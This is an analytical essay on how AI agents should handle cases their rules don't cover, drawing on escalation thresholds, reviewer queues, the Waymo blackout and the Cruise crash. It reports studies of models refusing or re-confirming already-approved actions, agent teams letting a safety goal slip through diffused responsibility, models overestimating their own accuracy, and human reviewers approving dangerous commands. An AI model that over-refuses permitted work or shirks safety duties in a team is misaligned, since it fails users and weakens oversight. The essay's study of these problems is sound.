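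The objection is correct, but it only refutes the claim that a detector can catch everything. A detector is useful if the airline does better with it than without it. Here it cuts the number of uncovered cases the agent mishandles from 1,000 a day to 100, provided someone resolves the flagged cases properly. HiL-Bench shows a similar contrast. It kept only tasks that models completed at most 5 percent of the time when they had no way to ask questions, and the best models now complete nearly 80 percent when they can ask. The airline can stop adding detectors when the next one would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

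That comparison also has to include false alarms. If each uncovered case costs $20, catching 900 a day saves at most $18,000, or about $3 per flag. If reviewing a flagged case costs more than that, acting without checking is cheaper for ordinary refunds, and the detector pays for itself only where mistakes are more expensive.

The reply is weaker against a fraudster, who can repeat any case the detector misses. Counting near-identical refunds might catch this sooner than a better detector would, because it doesn't depend on recognising that any single case is wrong.

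## Referring uncovered cases to people

When a detector flags a case, the agent can act anyway or refer it to a person. The person's time costs money and the customer has to wait, so the agent needs a rule for when to refer.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right about a case. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it asks, the company pays for the person's time and, for the moment, we can assume that the person always decides correctly. Asking is cheaper when

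cost of asking < (1 − *p*) × cost of an error

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. If asking costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 95 percent. An agent that is 90 percent sure should ask, because acting would cost $10 on average, but one that is 97 percent sure should act, because the average cost falls to $3.

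The hypothetical airline's detector flags 5,850 cases a day, of which 900 are truly uncovered. If the agent would handle the other 4,950 acceptably, it has about an 85 percent chance of being right on a flagged case. If an error costs $100, the airline should refer every flagged case. If an error costs $20, the threshold for letting the agent act drops to 75 percent, so the agent should handle all of them.

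People make mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible model, and the same algebra works for a person. The helper's chance of being right replaces the 1 in the formula, so a reviewer who is right 97 percent of the time lowers the threshold from 95 to 92 percent. For the airline's flagged cases, with $100 errors, asking is worth the cost only if reviewers are right at least 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes will be right 85 percent of the time, only five points short of that requirement.

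### Where models set the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who also worked on the torn-shirt experiment, measured the threshold that eight language models apply. They used records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether lenders approved loans and whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

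That level was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100 percent, so the fitted line had them escalating more than half of their decisions even when they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company replaces one model with another, its referrals could multiply or nearly stop even though its policy hasn't changed.

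Without the hint, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent).

The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as asking, which means a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. This information alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of right choices only slightly, from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. When the model also reasoned at length before choosing, it reached 78.8 percent. Both together raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

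Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation worked better still. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which the training had left out. When the researchers removed the hint, its score fell to about 84 percent because it made up an accuracy figure, though it did the arithmetic correctly. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. An airline can supply that figure from its records for familiar kinds of case, but not for new kinds, where the agent most needs it.

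### How many people it takes

If each referral takes six minutes, the airline's 5,850 daily referrals would take 585 hours, or about 73 eight-hour shifts. At $5 a review, they would cost $29,250 a day. If each error costs $100, catching all 900 uncovered cases would save $90,000, so the airline could afford the reviews.

Even on a quiet day, the airline needs somewhat more staff than this. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the referrals would keep 24.4 people constantly busy. But referrals arrive at random times, and some take longer than others. Under Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, customers would wait just over eight minutes on average with 25 reviewers and about 40 seconds with 28.

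The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. Suppose instead that something goes wrong while 40 reviewers are on duty, enough to handle 400 cases an hour. Cases arrive at 600 an hour for three hours, then at 200 an hour.

| Hour | Arrivals | Handled | Still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
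| 4 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 400 | 0 |

Arrivals average exactly 400 an hour over the six hours, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no shortage. But a passenger whose case arrives at the end of the third hour waits 90 minutes. If her flight leaves in an hour, the answer comes too late to help her, even if it is correct.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats a late answer to a referral as a failure of escalation. A referral is useless if the answer comes too late to undo the action, so a company writing the rule for when agents ask also needs to decide how many people will answer.

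The cost of asking also changes during the day. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, point out that most earlier work treats it as fixed, although each new referral delays everyone behind it in the queue. If a long queue adds $20 of delay to the $5 review, the confidence below which the agent should refer a case with a possible $100 error falls from 95 to 75 percent, so it should refer fewer cases. But queues tend to grow when conditions have changed and the agent has become less reliable, which is a reason to refer more. In their mathematical model, if demand is heavy enough and the agent unreliable enough, no referral rule can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

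### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo already had a rule that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

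According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

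The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule itself mostly worked. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though ordinary traffic and other causes explain some of them. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

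Waymo had a sound rule for dark signals, so they were not uncovered cases, and the queue came from the company's extra caution. But a single event can also produce hundreds of uncovered cases at once. On most days, a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars might average one minute of help per car each hour, which would keep about 13 people busy. If a blackout raised that to ten minutes per car, the company would need about 133 people. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot work out how large a surge it could have absorbed.

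Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so a company that answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while another is still blocking it.

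Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. This gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests, so one decision about the region replaces many about single intersections.

This repair suits blackouts but may not help with the next mass event. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). There is no sign that a backlog of requests caused this, but a single event again disabled many cars at once. The mayor linked the two episodes in a letter and asked for proof that such fleets can handle large-scale incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

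### How closely people look

Having enough reviewers to answer every request on time is not sufficient if they approve requests without reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study with its agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of testers who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

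The model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the model alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking weak. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer with her own files at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, although the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. We would not use 13.6 percent as an estimate for other workplaces, but it is low enough that a company should measure its own figure before relying on human approval.

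In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, because some of those who rejected plans presumably just wanted something different.

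If reviewers are inattentive, the airline can lose the benefit of referring cases to them. At a saving of $100 per catch, reviewers must catch about a third of the 900 uncovered cases to cover the $29,250 daily cost of review. If they caught 13.6 percent, they would save about $12,240, and the airline would do better to let the agent act.

If reviewers tire, referring more cases to them can make the outcome worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of cases and then gets steadily worse. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. With a capacity of 50 cases, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 72 percent let through 22 percent. Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the result shows only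 that the best referral rate may be below 100 percent.

Surges probably make this problem worse. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model of office work, reviewers with a long queue become more selective about which outputs they check. They would then check the smallest share of outputs during an event like the blackout, when the agent is most likely to be wrong.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the referrals and recording how many they catch. It also proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the company must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff.

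### When several agents could raise the alarm

Referral becomes harder when a team of agents shares the work, because each agent can leave the problem to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, both had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible for the patients in the test, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed.

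Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, so a team's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

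The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and less likely to fix any harm they found. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but only 16 percent of the gap on the news task, where the effect could be due to chance.

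Requiring agents to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. An agent that never looks at the whole system won't find the concerns it is supposed to escalate. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for ensuring that the whole system met them, with permission to change any agent's code. The teams included no people, and every agent was a Claude model. Still, a company whose agents share a job would be wise to make one of them responsible for referring problems to people.

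Splitting the judgment among several agents can also produce too many referrals. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026), in *DiscernBench*, gave eight models 2,400 requests based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. The models had to comply, refuse or escalate. A single agent escalated 3.79 percent of the cases that didn't need it. When three specialists looked separately for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and another agent combined their advice, the rate rose to 28.27 percent. The design probably explains much of the increase, because each specialist was told to look for one reason to worry.

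### Getting more from fewer questions

Defenders of escalation can reply that a well-run company could group similar cases and answer them together instead of asking people 5,850 separate questions a day. Suppose the extra 400 cases an hour in the surge described above all come from one failed booking system. If a supervisor settles them with a single decision after half an hour, the backlog peaks at 100 cases instead of 600. Waymo's regional blackout marker works similarly. But it is difficult to recognise which cases belong together. A passenger who will miss a connection needs a different answer from one who won't, and a fraudster may describe his claim in the same words as an honest passenger. The supervisor should therefore read a sample of the group before answering.

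Answers can also become precedents, so nobody has to decide the same question twice. If the airline's staff turn every answer into a clause overnight and the tail is moderate (*a* = 0.5), new exceptions fall from 1,000 to 52 a day after a year. But the detector still wrongly flags 5 percent of covered cases, so referrals fall only from 5,850 to about 5,040 a day, and fewer than one in 100 of those is a real exception. Few reviewers would stay alert with so many false alarms. The airline therefore also has to record the false alarms and use them to stop the detector from flagging similar cases.

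A precedent can easily cover more than the person who set it intended. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By clicking it, a user approves the command on the screen and may also approve later commands they have never seen. A safer precedent would record the facts the decision depended on and expire after a fixed time.

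A second model can filter the referrals before people see them. The second check described in the previous section would leave about 1,060 referrals a day, which would take 13 shifts to review instead of 73, but it would also drop 90 uncovered cases. It would save about $24,000 a day in review costs, so it pays for itself as long as a missed case costs less than about $266. Anthropic's reviewing model caught far more than people did, which supports using a model here. But *DiscernBench* gives a reason not to use a committee of specialists as the filter, because they could send people more cases.

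The most promising reply is to refer only high-stakes decisions to people, as the threshold formula already implies. On a flagged case with a 15 percent chance of error, a $5 review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $32. If one flagged case in ten is above that level, the airline has 585 referrals a day, which take about seven shifts to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which selective escalation caught about 15 percent more problems than blanket oversight at the same rate of false alarms. Anthropic argues for auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

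High stakes alone don't make people attentive, however. 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous commands, which appeared in the same kind of prompt as everything else. Important decisions probably need to reach people separately and in small numbers, with the reasons and consequences explained, more like a plan than a permission prompt. A fraudster can also stay below the limit by splitting a large claim into small ones, so the software should add up each customer's claims before comparing the total with the limit.

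The stakes of a case can also depend on how many similar cases occur at the same time. One robotaxi that waits two minutes at an intersection does almost no harm, and a system that ranked each request separately would put it near the bottom of the queue. On the night of the blackout, hundreds of such stops filled streets that ambulances and fire engines needed. A company therefore needs someone who watches the total number of referrals as well as the individual cases, and has the authority to suspend the service before the queue becomes unmanageable.

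## Choosing what the agent does when its rules run out

Some referrals get no answer in time. The agent then falls back on a default, meaning whatever it does when no rule decides a case and nobody replies. Suppose every reviewer is busy when the passenger on the postponed flight asks to switch, which one clause allows and another forbids. The airline could have given its agent any of these defaults:

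| Default | What the agent does for her | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Tells her it cannot change the flight | Simple and predictable | She misses a connection |
| Stop | Leaves the task where it stands | Limits the damage from a bad plan | She has no seat, if the agent has already cancelled the old one |
| Wait for an answer | Keeps the request open until a reviewer replies | A person makes the decision | The other flight leaves first |
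| Take the most reversible step | Holds a seat on the other flight and keeps her present one | Leaves both verdicts open | Held seats keep other passengers off the plane |
| Finish the safe part and report | Sends the meal voucher she is due and tells staff about the two clauses | She gets something, and staff learn of the conflict | The flight was the only part she cared about |

Holding a second seat looks best here, but the agent can do it only if the airline has built a tool for holding seats.

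A default can also come in degrees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent outside its normal conditions should first lose some of its permitted actions or have to check in sooner. In worse cases, a human could take over or the agent could make a planned safe stop. In the paper's example, a care robot with three rooms to visit skips one that is closed for a clinical procedure, visits the other two, and drives more slowly along a dim corridor. This is a position paper and does not test the design.

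All of these defaults have consequences. If the agent does nothing, the passenger stays on the late flight, just as she would if the airline had decided against her. Doing nothing is harmless only if the situation will be the same when someone gets to it. A torn shirt will be in the same state tomorrow, but a car that stops in the road becomes an obstacle immediately, as the robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

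### Comparing the cost of refusing and acting

Suppose a refusal costs the airline $40 on average in lost goodwill and later staff time. If acting carries a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 loss, its expected cost is $20, so the agent should act. If acting also carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $200,000 loss, its expected cost rises by $200 to $220, so the agent should refuse.

The verdict therefore depends on how often the large loss happens, which is the number the airline knows least about. Acting and refusing cost the same when the loss happens once in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a log of 1,000 cases still has a 37 percent chance of containing no such loss. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the airline would need about 30,000 comparable cases without a loss, but a new kind of case that the rules don't cover has few comparable cases or none.

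*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a mathematical paper on when a specialised agent should act or escalate, calculates the expected loss from disasters by multiplying how often dangerous cases arrive, the share the detector misses, and the loss from each missed case. Qian advises designers to improve the detector and cap the loss rather than rely on the estimated frequency, because past records are least reliable for rare events.

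If software limits any single loss to $2,000, acting costs the airline $22 and is again cheaper than refusing. Even if the rare event were ten times as common as the airline thought, acting would cost $40, the same as refusing. The airline can therefore choose a default without knowing the frequency well. But some losses have no such limit, including losses from a published passenger database or an injury.

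Refusal is also an expensive way to deal with false alarms. Refusing all 5,850 cases that the airline's detector flags each day would cost $234,000, or $40 a case. That saves money only if acting on the 900 cases the rules really don't cover would lose more than $260 each on average. Asking a person costs $5 a case, so for most flagged cases, refusal makes sense only after the airline has tried and failed to get an answer.

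### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A default is itself a rule, and it can have exceptions that its authors did not foresee. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had a default for what its cars did after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

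On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started pulling over to the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the engineering firm Exponent traced the car's second movement to a mistake about where the impact was. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the software moves the car to the outermost lane before stopping. The car was already in that lane, but its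 map had the lane's edge wrong, so the car kept going.

One part of the default was cautious and worked as intended. The software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it responded the same way even though it failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. A cruder safeguard also helped. Her body held back one of the wheels, and the car stopped when the software detected that the wheels were turning unequally. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

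Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal risk condition", the engineers' term for the state the car was trying to reach, means only a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee minimal risk. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets led the designers to prioritise clearing the road quickly. If so, they wrote a rule to avoid one drawback of stopping, and that rule caused the worse injury.

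They probably would not have learned of the fault from experience. After the crash, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Cruise's count, its fleet had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision was between 61 and 95 percent. This is the airline's problem with the $200,000 loss again, except that here the loss was a person's injuries, which no software could cap.

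Qian's main theorem helps explain what went wrong. If a detector receives information that looks the same for a safe group of cases and a disastrous group, it must act equally often in both. Software that pulls the car over after 80 percent of harmless collisions will also do so after 80 percent of collisions that look the same to it but have someone under the car. Fixing this requires better information, because no threshold can separate the two groups. The car's left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software that chose the response did not use that information.

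Cruise issued an update that would have kept the car still that night. Staying still is a better default for this kind of crash, but it would be wrong on a railway crossing. Critics of written rules can fairly cite the crash as evidence that their argument applies to fallbacks too. It is weaker evidence against simple fallbacks, because a plain rule to stop after any collision and wait for a person would have prevented the car from dragging the woman.

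### Cones on robotaxis

Once people learn what triggers a default, they can trigger it on purpose. In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco. Each car turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of these incidents over a few months. The group objected to the city's use as a testing ground. Its instructions, quoted in Fortune (2023), told people to check that the car was empty first.

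The attack needed no technical skill. A reporter from Mission Local watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. Placing each cone took the activists a few seconds, and the company then had to send a crew, which could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

Ziwen Wan, a researcher who studied open-source driving software, told NPR in a report carried by KQED that designers make such software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. As a result, a car sometimes fails to drive normally when it would be safe to. Removing this cautious default would be risky, since an unexplained object on a car's hood is often a reason to stop.

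Other people have used the cars' defaults against passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo in January and threatened to kill the three people inside. A taxi driver would have driven away, but the car would not move with a person standing so close, and Waymo's support staff said they would not move it either. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders distracted the man and he stepped away.

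At least one passenger in that position was comfortable with the default. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on electric bikes, said he had felt safe and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. A car that drives away from threatening people will sometimes misjudge who is threatening and could run someone over. Waymo's choice is defensible, but people can exploit it by standing in front of the car.

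A software agent has similar weaknesses. Suppose the airline's agent freezes a booking whenever it receives a suspicious request. Someone with a grudge could send such requests in a passenger's name on the morning of her flight and lock her out of her booking. The airline can limit the abuse by acting only on requests from logged-in accounts, freezing only the disputed change instead of the whole booking, and ending the freeze after a fixed time. It should also count how often the agent uses each default, because a sudden rise may mean that someone has learned to trigger it deliberately.

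### Agents that hold back too often

Models can also refuse when they have everything they need to complete a task, which researchers call over-refusal. No rule prevents them from acting in these cases, unlike in the torn shirt example, where the agent refused because it was applying a rule.

Training can accidentally teach an agent to refuse tasks it could do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that called a tool on all 400 prompts in a set of simple programming tasks, as it should have. After further training on a public collection of agent records, it answered 374 of the 400 without calling a tool. About 780 of the sampled records contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and the model had extended these refusals to requests of a similar form. The researchers removed such records and added examples of when to refuse. The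 resulting model still declined 180 of 240 prompts for which it had no suitable tool. Small models are probably more prone to this problem than large ones, but a company that trains its own agent should test it on tasks it ought to accept.

Larger models have a milder form of the problem. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on simulated work in personnel records and server management. In 24 of the scenarios, the user had already approved the exact action. For example, the agent offers to pay Sarah Smith a $1,000 bonus, and the user confirms. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 7 of the 24 actions, even though it was told to proceed efficiently and not delay. GPT-4o carried out 19. When the researchers added mild advice to avoid guessing and to make sure that users wanted sensitive operations, GPT-4o carried out only one.

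A failure in this test could be as small as asking for confirmation a second time, which does much less harm than losing a task. Still, if the airline's agent asked one needless question in 70 percent of its 99,000 covered cases, and each took a passenger 30 seconds to answer, passengers would spend nearly 580 hours a day on them. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since most airline requests are less sensitive than a payroll change. Needless questions may also teach people to approve without reading, which would weaken the confirmations that matter.

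### The case for informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that rushing ahead and holding back both come from treating a pause as a failure. Many benchmarks score only completed tasks, so an agent may get credit for guessing a missing detail and none for asking about it. They cite a finding that some graders give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

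Their alternative, informed abstention, is a pause with a stated reason and a next step. The agent holds back one action without abandoning the task, names the condition that is missing, and keeps a record for later review. Three kinds of gap trigger it:

- **Missing details.** A user says, "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", but the company employs two Sarahs and the form requires a reason. The agent asks which Sarah and why.
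- **Unconfirmed facts.** The agent has restarted a server and cannot tell whether it is running again. It makes a limited check, and hands the problem to a person if that does not settle it.
- **Missing approval.** The next step would commit the company to something that the user has not clearly approved. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for permission.

The researchers built these as software checks that run before or around a tool call, with a separate model judging whether the user had approved. For four of the seven models, the table compares no policy, a written policy in the agent's instructions, and the software checks.

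| Model | Dangerous requests stopped: none / written / checks | Approved actions carried out, of 24: none / written / checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 19 / 1 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 78% / 90% | 17 / 19 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 7 / 2 / 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 11 / 15 / 22 |

Every model stopped more of the dangerous requests with the checks than with the written policy alone. The researchers attribute the remaining 9 to 12.5 percent to agents that declined on their own before calling a tool. If that is right, few of those cases involved any harm, and the percentages understate how well the checks worked.

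The improvement on approved actions is harder to interpret. In the arrangement with checks, the agent's instructions also included a new sentence telling it not to ask again once the user had said yes. That sentence alone might account for much of the gain, and the experiment did not test it without the checks. The 24 approved actions also probably represent only four distinct situations, because the 144 scenarios consist of 24 hand-written ones and five paraphrases of each.

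Other evidence suggests that a written instruction to hold back works unevenly. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search results could not answer. For three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an instruction in the prompt raised the share of these questions on which they abstained from 24.4 to 32.3 percent, while a search tool that refused and explained why raised it to 83.7 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction worked better, raising the share from 1.4 to 17.3 percent, while the tool's refusal raised it only to 3.2 percent. A company therefore cannot assume that a default that works with one model will work with its successor. A check that blocks the action doesn't depend on how the model responds, although it cannot stop the model from stating a wrong answer.

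Informed abstention seems clearly better than a bare refusal, because the user learns what to supply and the company learns what was missing. It suits agents with a fixed set of tools, for which a small team can list the required details and approvals. With hundreds of tools, as the researchers acknowledge, writing those lists becomes a governance problem of its own. The method would also miss the torn-shirt request, which has none of the three gaps.

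### How much a default can do

An agent that escalates every case can never lose more per case than escalation costs. Qian treats this as only a baseline, because such an agent gains nothing from its own skill. The airline's refusals similarly limit its cost to about $40 a case, though the passenger who misses her connection may lose far more.

That limit applies to one case at a time. If an airspace closure brings 10,000 requests in a morning that the rules don't cover, refusing them all costs $400,000. The limit also holds only if something triggers the default and the default itself does no harm. A cap in the payment software is more dependable because it works even when the agent does not notice anything unusual.

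No default action gets the passenger onto the right flight. How much this matters depends on how quickly new kinds of case run out. After a year of steady rule-writing, the airline with the lightest tail in the earlier table would meet about nine new exceptions a day, so its agent could refuse them all and a manager could telephone each passenger. With the heaviest tail, the airline would still meet about 300 a day, and an agent that refused them would protect the airline without helping those passengers.

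## Training agents to judge exceptions

An agent has to recognise when to make an exception to a rule if it is to help the customers whom a default would fail. Learned exception handling is meant to teach this by training a model on people's decisions or their reasons for them. It could deal with the torn shirt directly, because the model would no longer stop at the first rule that clearly applies.

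Researchers tested models on exceptions before companies used the models as agents. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected cases where people might think it acceptable to break a moral rule, and had models predict people's judgments. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who ran the torn-shirt experiment, had models make the decisions themselves.

### How people and models treated small violations

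The experiment used ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of the request. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, an airline does not allow changes to saver fares, but a customer wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father. In the mildest version the father is leaving for a vacation, and in the most serious he is leaving for a hospice.

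In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and version.

| Request | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Buy flour one cent over the limit | 92.3% |
| Run a red light on an empty road to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps to a family one dollar over the income limit | 79.1% |
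| Take back a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The researchers gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same requests. In many combinations, the models refused almost every time, however small the violation. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48.

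These answers show what the public would do with somebody else's policy. A shop would probably welcome an agent that takes back torn shirts. But an airline sells saver fares cheaply because passengers can't change them, and a welfare counsellor who ignores an income limit may be breaking the law. The researchers accept that professionals may follow policy more closely than the public does, and that rigidity may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

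### Comparing three remedies

The researchers then tried to bring the models' refusal rates closer to people's. For each combination, they measured the gap between the two rates. If people refuse 20 percent of the time and the model refuses 90 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points.

Their first remedy, a prompt telling the model to reason from outcomes, duties or good character, hardly helped. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour at $10.01 under all three theories, each time giving a reason in that theory's terms. When it was told to reason from outcomes, for example, its reason was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. An agent's stated reasons may therefore reveal little about why it made a decision.

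The second remedy, step-by-step reasoning, reduced GPT-4o-mini's average gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on the people's own answers. The researchers trained a separate model for each scenario, either on yes-or-no answers alone or on answers with the person's reason.

| Model and training data | Gap before training | Gap on the same scenario | Gap on other scenarios |
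|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 303 yes-or-no answers | 42.6 | 29.3 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, 50 answers with reasons | 42.6 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 303 yes-or-no answers | 37.4 | 16.2 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 303 answers with reasons | 37.4 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with reasons than from 303 without. A plausible explanation is that a bare "yes" doesn't show why the person bought the flour. He may have bought it because it cost only a cent extra, because the cake mattered, or because he ignores limits in general. The reason "It's only a penny more" identifies the feature that decided the case, and the same feature appears in cases about pizza deliveries and credit scores.

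Gemini's results don't fit this account, since training on yes-or-no answers brought its judgments closer to people's than training on reasons did. The GPT-4o comparison is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies, leaving five scenarios with reasons and four without. We think reasons have a real advantage for GPT-4o, but we would not assume the same for every model.

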